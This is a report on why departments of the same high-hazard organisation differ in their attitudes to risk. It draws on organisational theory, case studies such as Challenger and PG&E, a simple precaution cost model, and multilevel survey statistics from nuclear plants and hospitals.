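# Why Units of the Same High-Hazard Organisation Develop Different Attitudes to Risk

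## Risk culture and the two explanations of why units differ

A high-hazard organisation is one whose normal work can cause deaths or large-scale damage if people lose control of it. Its departments often treat danger differently, even when they answer to one board and follow the same written rules. For example, NorthStar Consulting Group found in its *Assessment of Pacific Gas and Electric Corporation* (2017) that the safety culture the Californian utility wanted was more firmly established in its gas and power-generation divisions than in its electricity transmission and distribution division.

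There are two main explanations for why departments of the same company differ in their attitudes to risk. The first is that a department's attitude comes from lasting features of its work, above all how dangerous the work is. The second is that it comes from circumstances that can change while the work stays the same, such as competition, budgets and strategy. It matters to anyone who runs or regulates the company which explanation is right, because a department made careful by its work will probably stay careful through a lean year or a change of chief executive, whereas one made careful by its circumstances may not.

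### Basic terms

*Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* (Carroll, 2004) uses "high-hazard" for industries in which a single accident would put many people at risk, such as nuclear power and aviation. The definition above also includes hospitals, where a mistake usually harms one patient at a time. A unit is any part of an organisation that has its own manager and task, such as a division, site, department, ward or team. Units sit inside one another (a ward inside a department, a department inside a hospital), so a difference that is clear at one level can be invisible at the next level up.

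Risk culture means the shared beliefs and habits by which a group notices, discusses, accepts or refuses risk. Where the risk is of accidents, people usually call it safety culture, a phrase that goes back to the International Atomic Energy Agency's analysis of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. Gisquet, Levy and Jeffroy (2017), in *Addressing Cultural Aspects of Organisations in High Risk Industries*, describe how the phrase spread to aerospace, chemicals, oil and health care, and how people have steadily complained that it is vague. For example, nuclear operators' incident reports often mention a "lack" of safety culture, but it is hard to tell what was lacking. Phillips (2023), in *Evidencing Multiple Risk Cultures*, notes that finance, too, still has no accepted definition of risk culture or way of measuring it.

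The sociologist Andrew Hopkins would drop the term "safety culture". In his chapter of Gilbert, Journé and colleagues' *Safety Cultures, Safety Models* (2018), he argues that culture belongs to groups, not individuals, so anyone who talks about culture has to say whose it is. The same person may take risks with a hang-gliding club at the weekend but none at the factory on Monday. He also warns against using culture as an explanation. Saying that refinery workers ignored procedures because they had a culture of ignoring them only repeats the observation, and it tends to stop people from asking about incentives, supervision or the quality of the procedures. That seems right, so an account of why units differ needs to explain each unit's culture.

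An organisation can be very cautious and still have a poor risk culture. *Risk culture in different bank businesses* (Di Antonio, 2017) gives the example of Chase Manhattan, an American bank that was very averse to risk in the 1970s and 1980s. Di Antonio describes a bank where people feared mistakes and shielded senior managers from bad news, and which adapted too slowly to its market. Its caution may have kept its loan losses down, but people there did not discuss risk well.

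Safety climate is what members of a group say, usually in a survey, about how much safety counts where they work. Glendon and Stanton (2000), in *Perspectives on safety culture*, compare a climate survey to a snapshot. It can record attitudes and perceptions at one moment, but not the deeper values that people rarely put into words, or how the group came to hold those values. Most of the numbers in research on safety culture come from such surveys, so strictly speaking they measure climate.

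A subculture is a culture that the members of one unit, profession or rank share and that differs from the culture of the rest of the organisation. Its boundaries need not follow the organisation chart. EDF, the French electricity company, found that a single detailed description of safety culture did not suit all the professions in its nuclear plants. EDF's specialist, writing with three colleagues from other industries in the same book as Hopkins, describes meetings at which operators and maintenance technicians explain to each other how they see the risks of their jobs. Di Antonio uses the psychologist Edgar Schein's distinction between pivotal values, which everyone in an organisation has to hold, and peripheral values, which some members need not hold. Subcultures differ over the peripheral values, while a group that rejects the pivotal ones is a counterculture.

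### How an average can hide a weak unit

Suppose a company has twenty units of equal size and surveys their safety climate on a scale from 0 to 100. Nineteen units average 75 and the last averages 45. The company's average is then 73.5, the same as if every unit scored 73.5. But accidents happen in particular units, and good habits in the other nineteen don't protect the people who work in the twentieth or live next to it.

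Researchers measure how far units differ with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in survey answers that lies between groups and not between individuals within them:

intraclass correlation = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + variance within groups)

The intraclass correlation is 0 if all the units have the same average, and 1 if the units differ and everyone inside a unit gives the same answer. In the invented company, the variance between units is 42.75. If individual answers within each unit have a standard deviation of 15, the variance within units is 225 and the intraclass correlation is about 0.16. One unit's average is thirty points below all the others, but units can seem hardly to matter because 84 per cent of the variation lies between individuals in the same unit.

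Surveys confirm that an organisation's average score can hide differences between its units. Sheedy and Griffin (2014), in *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions*, surveyed 113 business units in three large banks in Australia and North America. They asked how much priority staff thought their unit gave to managing risk, which they concede is closer to climate than to culture. In more than 95 per cent of the units, members largely agreed with each other, whether they rated the unit well or badly. The three banks had significantly different averages, but Sheedy and Griffin caution that ranking banks this way may mislead, because most of the variation in scores arose at the level of the business unit. Senior staff also rated the culture significantly higher than junior staff did, so a board that relies on its managers' impressions will probably think too well of the company.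 Deilkås and Hofoss (2010), in *Patient safety culture lives in departments and wards*, similarly warn that figures for whole departments in a Norwegian hospital can hide differences between wards.

A single score can also mislead by combining process safety with personal safety. Process safety is the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions in a plant, while personal safety is the prevention of falls, cuts and similar injuries. A site can be strict about hard hats and handrails but careless about corroded pipes, and an overall safety score will not show the difference.

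### Structural, contingent and inherited factors

Di Antonio sorts the causes of a bank division's risk culture by how closely they are tied to its business. Structural factors are lasting features of the work, such as how hazardous it is and how quickly errors show. A crew that maintains high-pressure gas pipes can destroy a street by mistake, unlike a payroll department. A trader's bad bet may lose money the same day, but a bad loan takes longer to go wrong, and physical equipment can take longer still. The gas pipe that ruptured under San Bruno, California, in 2010 had been in the ground since 1956. NorthStar accepted a mild form of the structural explanation when it wrote that hydroelectric, fossil-fuel and nuclear generation carry different risks, and that nobody should expect precisely the same culture in every office and district.

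Contingent factors, such as competition, are circumstances that can change while the work stays the same. Di Antonio argues that when a market becomes more competitive, financial results and rankings come to matter more than managing risk carefully. Outside banking, the usual name for this is production pressure, the push to deliver output, keep a schedule or save money when that competes with precaution. But competition can also have the opposite effect. In Britain in the 1990s, fund managers in a very competitive market became so afraid of doing worse than their rivals that they copied one another and took fewer risks.

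The consequences that managers face after an accident are another contingent factor. Hopkins describes a South Korean shipyard that was building vessels for the oil company Shell. Many workers died in Korean yards at the time, and some people attributed this to national culture. Shell insisted that the yard dismiss managers when workers were killed, and Hopkins reports that safety improved dramatically, even though the hazards of shipbuilding had not changed. However, he gives no accident figures, and Shell also supervised the contract closely, so the case shows that a change of circumstances can affect safety, but not by how much.

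Di Antonio acknowledges that he found no statistical work on how a bank's line of business relates to its risk culture, and that he could not test the links he proposes or say which factors matter most. Banks also earn money by taking financial risks, whereas a refinery earns nothing from the chance of an explosion. His categories are useful for sorting causes in high-hazard organisations, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

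A few factors are hard to classify as structural or contingent, and history is the hardest. Di Antonio lists it as contingent, yet in his own account a long run of stable markets and good results made retail banks prudent, and that prudence lasted for decades. Such cases are better called inherited factors, meaning habits or arrangements that began in past circumstances and have outlasted them, such as a maintenance routine that a factory keeps long after the company that introduced it has sold the site. An inherited factor has a contingent origin, but from day to day it is about as stable as the hazard. Newcomers keep it going because, as Sheedy and Griffin point out, they learn a group's norms more by watching respected colleagues than by reading manuals.

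Reporting lines are harder to classify. They are contingent because a chief executive can change them quickly, but they often last for years and shape what people do throughout. After its Gulf of Mexico well blew out in 2010, the oil company BP set up a safety and operational risk function with a manager in each business unit. These managers reported to a more senior safety manager rather than to the head of the unit, so they could oppose the head without risking their careers. Hopkins concludes that structure, by which he means the organisation chart, creates culture. A structural factor, in the sense used above, is instead a feature of the work. One workable test is whether the company could do the same work without the factor. If not, the factor is structural. Otherwise, it is contingent while the reasons for it still hold and inherited once they have gone.

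The hazard can change too. A power line through a forest becomes more dangerous in a drought. In the 1980s, British retail banks, which had been fairly conservative local lenders, began to expand into riskier wholesale business, and their branches came under pressure to sell. Di Antonio, drawing on earlier research, describes tellers who came to see themselves as sellers. This change of strategy brought new hazards, so the contingent cause worked partly through a structural one. The two explanations are therefore rivals only for a particular period and a particular piece of work, so it helps to specify both.

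### Comparisons that can separate the explanations

BP's five US refineries did the same basic work with the same basic hazards, and so, on a smaller scale, do hospital wards that treat similar patients. If hazard determines culture, units like these should have similar cultures, but if circumstances or inheritance determine it, their cultures should differ according to their budgets, managers or former owners. Sheedy and Griffin's study of banks provides some evidence for circumstances, since units within the same business line of the same bank had different scores. However, the business lines were broad (one covered both retail and commercial banking), so the units may have been doing different jobs. Units whose hazards really match are hard to find. *Are measurements of patient safety culture and adverse events valid and reliable?* compares two medical departments of a Norwegian hospital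 trust that had similar functions and significantly different safety cultures, but even there one department had more cancer patients than the other.

Pacific Gas and Electric's divisions have the same owner but face different hazards. If the structural explanation is right, their ranking on risk culture should follow the hazards of their work, and other utilities with the same mix of work should show the same ranking. If the contingent explanation is right, the ranking should follow recent accidents, spending and leadership, and might be reversed ten years later. A study of one company at one time cannot settle which is right, because hazards and history often predict the same ranking. The gas division, for example, has different hazards from the electricity division, but it also had the pipeline explosion at San Bruno that killed eight people.

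The structural explanation also has to predict whether great danger makes people careful or gets them used to danger, since it could do either. *Patient safety culture in resource-limited healthcare settings* (2025), a survey of several hospitals, found significant differences between types of clinical unit but none between the hospitals, which suggests that the type of work matters. But the lowest scores came from intensive care, where the patients are sickest and a mistake is most likely to kill.

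The most direct way to test the contingent explanation is to compare one unit before and after its circumstances change. Air forces provide such a test when they are given cost targets and the flying continues as before. If the culture weakens soon afterwards, hazard alone cannot explain the change. If the culture stays the same, that is evidence against the contingent explanation, at least for changes of that size. Glendon and Stanton describe an industrial company that gave its staff the same safety climate questionnaire in 1994 and 1997. Scores improved significantly on seven scales, including work pressure and the adequacy of procedures, so climate can change considerably in three years. But they had no similar company without the changes for comparison, so other events in those years may have contributed to the improvement.

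Following a unit over time also doesn't show whether a culture that survives a change of circumstances persists because of the hazard or out of habit. To tell which, researchers can compare units that face the same hazard. If two refineries do the same work and have differed for twenty years under the same owner, the hazard cannot explain the difference and recent circumstances probably cannot either, leaving inheritance as the remaining explanation.

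OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that develop AI models, allow comparisons of both kinds. Their research teams train and test models, their product teams build services from them, and their deployment teams release and monitor them, so people in the same company face different hazards. Competition has also grown while the teams have been doing this work. But the models have become more capable over the same period, which complicates the comparison because the hazard has changed along with the circumstances.

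## What theories of organisation say produces the difference

Sociologists, engineers and management researchers have proposed several theories of what shapes a unit's attitude to risk. Some start from the work itself and so belong with the structural explanation. Others start from the pressure on the people who do the work, and one starts from how tightly a group binds and regulates its members. Each theory must explain the steps by which its cause produces the attitude, and that explanation is usually its weakest part.

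### Departments and their environments

In 1967 Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School compared the research, production and sales departments of six companies in the plastics industry. Each department dealt with a different part of the outside world. Researchers worked on scientific questions that might stay open for years, while production staff worked with machines and raw materials and soon knew whether a batch was good. Lawrence and Lorsch called the resulting differences between departments "differentiation". *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures*, a later article, quotes their definition, in which each subsystem "tends to develop particular attributes" to suit the demands of its environment. Earlier writers had used the word only for the formal division of labour, but Lawrence and Lorsch also applied it to how people behave.

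They compared departments' goals, time horizons and formality, among other attributes. In production, where tasks repeat and results come quickly, managers can write rules and check the work against them. People who think about this week's output and costs do well there, and newcomers learn to think the same way. In research, detailed rules are less useful because nobody knows yet which method will work, so the department stays informal and looks further ahead.

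Lawrence and Lorsch's account has to be extended to cover risk, because they were not writing about danger. A formal department with a short time horizon will probably deal well with a hazard that is quickly visible and covered by a rule, such as a missing machine guard. It may deal badly with corrosion, where an inspection paid for this year prevents a leak ten years later. A research laboratory might discuss an uncertain danger more openly but follow a checklist less reliably. If so, ranking the two on one scale from careless to careful is misleading, because they are careful about different things.

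It is hard to tell whether a department's environment shaped its culture or its culture shaped how managers saw the environment. Lawrence and Lorsch measured each environment's uncertainty partly by asking executives, whose answers could reflect the habits that the environment is supposed to explain. Researchers can avoid this problem by using facts that outsiders can check, such as how long a faulty weld takes to leak. Even then, the account explains only differences between departments that do different jobs.

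### Technology and what people can learn from it

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, starts from the technology. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, he describes systems by two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another so fast, or with so little slack, that people cannot stop to correct a mistake. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely disrupts the others. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argues that such systems will sometimes have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them.

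Complexity and tight coupling call for different habits. When faults interact unexpectedly, the people nearest the equipment need freedom to investigate and improvise, because no rulebook covers what is happening. When there is no slack, they need to carry out a drilled procedure at once. Perrow thought that no organisation could both allow this freedom and demand such obedience, so a nuclear plant would always be badly organised for part of its task. The same reasoning suggests why units might treat mistakes differently. A unit with plenty of slack usually has time to recover from a mistake, so it can treat it as something to learn from. Where the effects of a mistake spread in seconds, managers are more likely to treat it as a breach of discipline, and people may then stop reporting mistakes.

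Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, came to disagree with Perrow after watching the crews of US Navy aircraft carriers in the 1980s. The crews kept to a strict hierarchy in routine work, but when the pace rose they deferred to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank. So one crew could have both habits that Perrow thought incompatible. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who sided with Perrow, replied in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that a good record can hide many near misses, and he found a series of them in the history of American nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to doubt that the carriers were as safe as they looked, but they do show that complex, tightly coupled work doesn't force a single culture on the people doing it.

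The hazard also affects how much a unit can learn from its own record. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, sorts hazards partly on this basis. A construction site has many small accidents, so its managers can count injuries to see whether safety is improving. Train collisions and hotel fires are rarer and larger, and protection against them has improved mostly through investigations of the latest disaster. Engineers cannot wait for a nuclear meltdown to learn from, so they calculate in advance how several independent defences might fail together. The plant's staff then have to keep the defences in the condition that the calculations assume.

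A year with few or no accidents is therefore some evidence that a large building firm's sites are safe, but almost no evidence that a reactor is safe, because a badly run reactor would probably have had such a year too. Rasmussen adds that every workplace has several kinds of hazard and needs a strategy for each. A refinery, for example, can learn little about its process safety from its injury count.

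### Operators, engineers and executives

Attitudes to risk can also differ by occupation and rank rather than department. Schein's *Three Cultures of Management* describes three occupational cultures found in most organisations. Operators run the plant, fly the aircraft or treat the patients. They learn from their work that unexpected things will happen whatever the rules say, and that they must then depend on one another, so they value trust, teamwork and the freedom to improvise. Engineers learn from their training that problems have abstract solutions, ideally free of human weaknesses. They look for safety in back-up systems and automation, and tend to see people as a source of error. Executives answer to boards and investors. As they rise, they manage other managers, lose sight of the basic work, rely on control systems and come to think mainly about money.

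Schein's account predicts that people who face the same hazard will disagree about it. He cites research on nuclear plants by John Carroll and Constance Perin, in which operators understood how the plant's systems depended on one another. The operators' plans for improvement often needed money for training and redesign, and sometimes meant bending formal procedures. Engineers wanted standard solutions that needed no human intervention, and executives concentrated on cost. As a result, often nothing changed, and the plants kept practices that people there considered less effective.

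Another of his cases, from a car company, involves no great danger but shows how two groups can differ in discussing risk. A design team learned to report problems as soon as they arose, whereas the company's custom was to wait until an engineer had a solution. The team wanted problems to surface early because a late change to the chassis could force changes to the tyres and then to the noise insulation. When the reports piled up, senior managers took them as a sign that the team was out of control and ordered it to restore order. The team finished well ahead of schedule and at lower cost, but the managers took the credit and the company disbanded the team.

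The clearest case is an aircraft that crashed a few miles short of the runway. The flight recorder showed that the flight engineer had shouted for several minutes that they were running out of fuel, while the pilot circled and tried to fix the landing gear. When researchers repeated the situation in a simulator, pilots took in the warning only if it came from a pilot of equal or higher rank. More warning lights would not have solved the problem, because crews could dismiss them as malfunctions. Everyone on board faced the same danger, so the size of the hazard cannot explain why the engineer reacted to it and the pilot did not.

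Schein also explains that such cultures last because engineers and executives learn more from their peers in other companies than from their own subordinates. A chief executive who has come to think like an operator will therefore probably have a successor who does not.

Schein is much less sure about operators. He concedes that their culture develops locally and that it is unclear what makes it any broader than the local unit. The management magazine strategy+business also notes that the names and descriptions of the three cultures are open to debate. The uncertainty about operators matters here because refineries and hospital wards differ mainly in how their operators work. Schein's answer is that an industry's core technology gives operators everywhere some common experience. For example, a chemical worker who once walked around the plant smelling and touching things now reads a screen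 in a control room. That seems plausible, but experience shared across an industry can't explain why two similar plants differ.

Part of what Schein describes as the occupational outlook of executives also comes from who owns the company, which can differ between organisations that do the same work. Schein limits his description mainly to chief executives who rose through the ranks, since founders and members of owning families can often keep a broader focus. A publicly owned utility has no shareholders, yet it can run the same power lines as an investor-owned one.

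### Rules and bonds within the group

Neo-Durkheimian theory explains a group's attitude to risk by its social organisation rather than by the hazard it faces. The British anthropologist Mary Douglas developed the theory from the work of the sociologist Émile Durkheim. Its two dimensions are "grid", how far rules and roles restrict what people do, and "group", how strongly people feel bound to one another. People who live with strict rules and strong bonds come to see that arrangement as the natural way to deal with things, including danger, and they defend it against colleagues who live differently. Combining high and low values of the two dimensions gives four "thought-styles", each with its own approach to risk.

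Phillips tested the theory on 543 employees of a British insurer that had 15,000 UK staff. She used questions about rules and bonds at work to assign each person a thought-style, and separately asked which of four statements about managing risk they preferred. The table gives the results, with the approaches to risk simplified.

| Thought-style | Rules | Bonds | Approach to risk in the matching statement | Staff with this style | All staff who preferred the statement | Staff with this style who preferred it |
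|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | Strict | Strong | Control it with careful procedures | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| Enclavist | Loose | Strong | Agree on a cautious approach together | 21% | 28% | 28% |
| Isolate | Strict | Weak | Leave it to those in authority, since luck plays a part | 17% | 7% | 3% |
| Individualist | Loose | Weak | Let individuals pursue opportunities | 7% | 21% | 22% |

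Phillips found the four thought-styles in the insurer, as the theory predicts. But the last two columns are nearly the same, which means that a person's style hardly helps to predict which statement about risk they prefer. A rough calculation from her percentages shows that about 34 per cent of respondents preferred the statement that matched their style, while about 33 per cent would have done so by chance.

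Phillips suggests that isolates, who are used to obeying rules, may have given the answer they thought the company or researcher expected. Her questions about rules also had low internal consistency, so she may have put some people in the wrong category and hidden a real link. Both explanations are possible, but if researchers can explain every mismatch by social pressure, it is hard to see what survey result would count against the theory. The 92 usable written comments fit the theory somewhat better. Hierarchists complained that colleagues applied the risk framework inconsistently, while isolates wrote about the company by name, as though they stood outside it.

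The insurer's departments also differed. Hierarchists made up 67 per cent of the 36 respondents in the UK risk department but only 31 per cent of the 13 in personal-lines underwriting, where isolates were the largest group. Phillips attributes this to people in control functions having to follow rules and cooperate with many other departments. This is a structural explanation, since the work produces the rules and bonds, which produce the attitude. Something similar could happen in a nuclear plant, where the hazard attracts regulators, who impose rules. Neo-Durkheimian theory may therefore describe the step between the work and the attitude in the structural explanation. But it can also fit the contingent explanation, because a merger or a new manager can change a group's rules and bonds while its work stays the same.

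Phillips also tested whether people's departments predicted which risks they ranked as most important, and found no statistically significant relationship. Cyber attacks and poor customer service ranked highest across the company, and she concluded that role and expertise were not the main influence on the rankings. But more than half of the 35 departments had fewer than ten respondents, so her test could easily have missed real differences. Her respondents were also ranking threats to an insurer's business, so the result can't show whether units of a high-hazard organisation would agree as much if some handled explosive gas and others did office work.

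### Cost, effort and drift

Rasmussen's account of accidents explains more than these accounts do about how a unit's attitude can change while its work stays the same. No instruction settles every detail of a job, so people try out different ways of doing it. He compares these small variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas. They have three limits: the company goes bankrupt if the work costs too much, the staff can't cope if it takes too much effort, and people lose control of the process if they stray too far from safe practice. Workers notice which variations save effort, and managers encourage those that save money. As a result, the way people work shifts away from bankruptcy and overwork and towards the limit of safe operation.

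People often can't tell that they are drifting. Hazardous plants have several independent defences, so when someone weakens one of them, nothing visible happens. How close a worker is to the limit also depends on what people elsewhere have done to the other defences. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. He traces the accident to decisions about the ship's design, the berths, cargo, passenger numbers, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. People in different departments were each trying to be cost-effective, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

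Two units with the same hazard can therefore develop different habits if one has a tighter budget or timetable. Safety campaigns counteract these pressures, but Rasmussen warns that they work only for as long as they continue. He also thinks people tend to use up any extra margin a safety improvement gives them, as drivers may when they get better brakes. He would prefer to make the limit of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it.

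Rasmussen's evidence comes largely from accidents. This is a weakness because investigators can nearly always find somebody who saved time or money before a disaster, but they don't hold inquiries into equally hard-pressed companies where nothing went wrong. He also includes Chernobyl among accidents that he attributes to competitive cost pressure, but a Soviet power station had output targets and no commercial rivals. He does not claim that drift always ends in disaster, since campaigns and visible limits can hold it back, but then nobody can predict which way a given unit will drift without measuring the pressures on both sides. He is not a purely contingent theorist, because he insists that researchers study each type of hazard separately.

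### Performance targets

Managers may also respond to financial pressure differently depending on how well they are doing. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, reviewed studies of how executives think about risk and found that they did not behave as decision theory recommends. They paid little attention to estimates of how likely each outcome was. Their choices depended heavily on which performance target they were focusing on, and they distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling.

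Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, explain the model that March and Shapira built from these findings. A manager whose results are disappointing can focus either on the target or on the survival point, where performance is so poor that the organisation fails. Managers who focus on the target take more risks as the shortfall grows, because they see it as a gap to close, while those who focus on the survival point take fewer, because they see it as a step towards failure. Audia and Greve add that people focus on whichever point is closer. This may explain why four earlier studies found that firms below target took more risks as results worsened, while two found that they took fewer.

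Audia and Greve tested the idea on 11 Japanese shipbuilders, using data from 1974 to 1995 and treating factory expansion as the risky decision. When results fell further below target, small firms took fewer risks, while large firms took more or did not change. Audia and Greve suggest that large firms had the resources to survive several bad years and so could keep thinking about the target.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) studied all large US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most common when airlines were close to their profit targets (summarised in Dawn, 2015). According to BYU, the risk fell as an airline moved away from its target in either direction. This counts against the idea that lack of money simply makes people careless, since the airlines with the worst results would then have had the most accidents. Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve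 also found that airlines with low profits changed their fleets more after accidents than profitable airlines did. INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones* attributes this to the less profitable airlines' greater concern with survival, which led them to sell aircraft models that people perceived as less safe.

These findings suggest that a division slightly short of its annual target may postpone maintenance, while another in the same company with no hope of meeting its target would have less reason to. Their positions could reverse the next year. However, a company can reduce its financial risk while increasing physical risk. A shipbuilder that cancels an expansion is being cautious with money, but it could also save money by cancelling inspections. The airline studies avoid this problem because Madsen counted accidents and Gaba and Greve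 examined how airlines responded to them. But they compare whole companies, and a division usually can't go bankrupt on its own. Its manager may fear closure or dismissal instead, and the shipbuilding and airline studies do not show whether that fear has the same effect.

### How Challenger's engineers came to accept damage

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986 and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that two rubber rings should have sealed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for years and, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), rejected the natural explanation that managers at NASA, the American space agency, had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the launch schedule.

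The engineers had expected no damage to the rings. When they found erosion after a flight in 1981, they investigated, concluded that the ring still had a safety margin and a second ring behind it, and accepted the damage. Later flights brought more damage, which they compared with what they had already accepted instead of with their original expectation. Each decision went through the proper reviews, and each safe return seemed to confirm that it was right. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that a group gradually comes to treat as normal what it would once have rejected.

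In Vaughan's account, production pressure contributed indirectly. The shuttle programme had promised frequent flights on a limited budget, and people had worked under those conditions for so long that they took them for granted. Engineers therefore accepted more risk without being ordered to. In this report's terms, the pressure began as a contingent factor and became an inherited one. If Vaughan is right, giving such a unit more money would not quickly restore its old standards, because its members would not think they had lowered them.

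Her account also helps answer whether great danger makes people careful or gets them used to it. The shuttle was as dangerous as almost any machine in use, but its engineers repeatedly saw warning signs that no harm followed. People probably get used to a danger when it often shows signs of trouble but rarely causes a disaster. This pattern depends on the work itself, so normalisation is also partly structural.

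On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the weather was too cold for the rings, and their managers overruled them. Critics see this as ordinary pressure from above, not a culture that everyone shared. Vaughan replies that the same group of engineers had accepted ring damage on earlier flights, and that the managers rejected the argument about cold by the group's usual standards of proof. This is fairly persuasive about the years before the launch but less so about the final evening, when the managers knew that their own engineers wanted to wait. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 strengthened her case, because pieces of insulating foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights and NASA had come to treat them as a maintenance problem. But Columbia belonged to the same agency, so it doesn't show how common normalisation is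 elsewhere.

### Why one observation cannot identify the cause

A small hazard and a strong pressure can lead to exactly the same behaviour. The following model is this reference's own illustration and comes from none of the theorists above. Suppose that a unit chooses an amount of precaution, x, to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

total expected cost = p·e^(−kx)·L + c·x

Here p is the probability of an accident if the unit takes no precautions, L is the loss that an accident would cause, and k is how quickly precaution reduces the probability. The cost of each unit of precaution is c, which includes lost output and delay as well as money, so production pressure raises it. A little more precaution reduces the expected loss at the rate k·p·e^(−kx)·L and costs c. The unit should stop where the two are equal, which gives:

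x* = ln(kpL/c) / k

This holds as long as kpL is greater than c. Otherwise precaution costs more than it saves and the unit takes none. The table shows three units with k = 1 and p = 0.1.

| Unit | L | c | Precaution, x* | Probability of an accident | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hazard, weak pressure | 1000 | 1 | 4.6 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Small hazard, weak pressure | 100 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.01 | 1 |
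| Large hazard, strong pressure | 1000 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.01 | 10 |

Cutting the loss from an accident to a tenth reduces precaution as much as making precaution ten times as expensive. An auditor would find the same amount of precaution in the last two units, and over many years they would have accidents equally often. But the unit under strong pressure has ten times the expected loss of the unit with the small hazard. The unit with the small hazard takes less precaution because it needs less, and telling it to copy the first unit would waste money.

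Normalisation can produce the same figure. Suppose the first unit has had a long run of safe years and its managers now believe that p is 0.01, although it is still 0.1. They will choose a precaution of 2.3, and the unit's true expected loss will rise from 1 to 10 without any change in its hazard or budget.

Managers don't solve equations like this, and the executives March and Shapira studied hardly used probabilities. But the difficulty remains for any unit that takes more precautions when the hazard is greater and fewer when the pressure is greater. Putting the same extra pressure on every unit would not resolve it, because doubling c lowers precaution by about 0.7 in all three units, whatever made it high or low to begin with. Researchers have to measure the hazard and the pressure separately, or find a case where the pressure on one unit stops. If c falls from 10 back to 1, the third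 unit should return to 4.6. If it stays at 2.3, the likely reason is habit or a mistaken belief about the danger.

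## Nuclear departments and hospital wards: how large the differences are

Much of the evidence on how far units differ comes from staff questionnaires at nuclear plants and hospitals. Answers usually vary far more within units than between them, so a person's unit seldom accounts for more than about a fifth of the variation. Even so, two wards in the same hospital can differ by more than ten points on a 100-point scale. The reasons for these differences are much less clear, because wards and departments differ in their managers and staff as well as in their hazards.

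### How a survey separates individuals, wards and departments

A nurse may give a low score because her whole department scores low, because her ward scores lower than the rest of the department, or because she is more critical than her colleagues. Researchers therefore treat each score as a sum:

score = hospital average + department difference + ward difference + individual difference

If the three differences are independent, their variances add up to the total variance. Multilevel modelling estimates how much of the total belongs to each level, and the share that belongs to wards and departments is called the intraclass correlation. The individual part also includes misreadings and careless answers, so a poor questionnaire makes units look more alike than they are.

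Suppose the total variance is 100 and 8 of it lies between wards, which makes the intraclass correlation 0.08. One nurse's answer is then a very poor guide to her ward. But individual differences partly cancel out in an average. With 25 respondents in each ward, the individual variance of 92 adds only 92/25, or 3.68, to the variance of the ward averages. The reliability of an average is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between wards:

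reliability = 8 ÷ (8 + 3.68) = 25(0.08) ÷ (1 + 24(0.08)) ≈ 0.68

With n respondents per ward and an intraclass correlation of r, the reliability of a ward's average score is nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r). If r is about 0.08, reliability is 0.47 with ten respondents and 0.81 with fifty. A survey can therefore detect real differences between wards even when they account for a small share of the variance, as long as enough people answer.

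A reliable difference may still be small. The standard deviation between these wards is √8, or 2.8 points, so a ward one standard deviation above the average and a ward one below it are 5.7 points apart. The same comparison between two colleagues on one ward gives a difference of 19 points.

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, provide evidence that even a small share of variation between sites can matter. They surveyed 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear power sites, about 46 at each. The site averages varied 3.71 times as much as expected by chance, which implies that only about 6 per cent of the variation in scores lay between sites. Yet the averages had a reliability of about 0.73, because each combined dozens of answers.

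Sites with higher average scores also tended to have fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns. The correlation was −0.37 in the year of the survey and −0.27 in the following year, so the scores could account for about 14 per cent of the variation in shutdowns between sites in the first year and 7 per cent in the second. However, staff answered between June and August 2010 and would have known about any shutdowns earlier that year. Those shutdowns may have lowered the scores, rather than a weak culture causing the shutdowns. The overall score had no correlation with the rate of injuries to workers in the year of the survey, which is a further reason to treat process safety and personal safety separately.

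### Wards in a hospital and in nursing homes

Deilkås and Hofoss studied 45 units of Akershus University Hospital, near Oslo. The units belonged to ten departments and were mostly wards, with some outpatient clinics and laboratories. In late 2006, 1,306 of the 1,911 clinical staff returned a questionnaire on seven subjects. The table shows the estimated variance in their scores at each level.

| Subject of the questions | Between individuals | Between wards | Between departments |
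|---|---|---|---|
| The unit's own managers | 79.4% | 13.2% | 7.4% |
| Teamwork | 81.1% | 13.8% | 5.2% |
| Job satisfaction | 84.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Safety climate | 85.7% | 9.0% | 5.2% |
| Working conditions | 85.7% | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| The hospital's senior managers | 93.1% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Whether stress and tiredness harm one's work | 98.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

Combining the ward and department variances in safety climate scores gives a standard deviation of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. A ward one standard deviation above the hospital's average would therefore score about 12 points higher than a ward one standard deviation below it. For opinions of the unit's own managers, the gap would be about 21 points.

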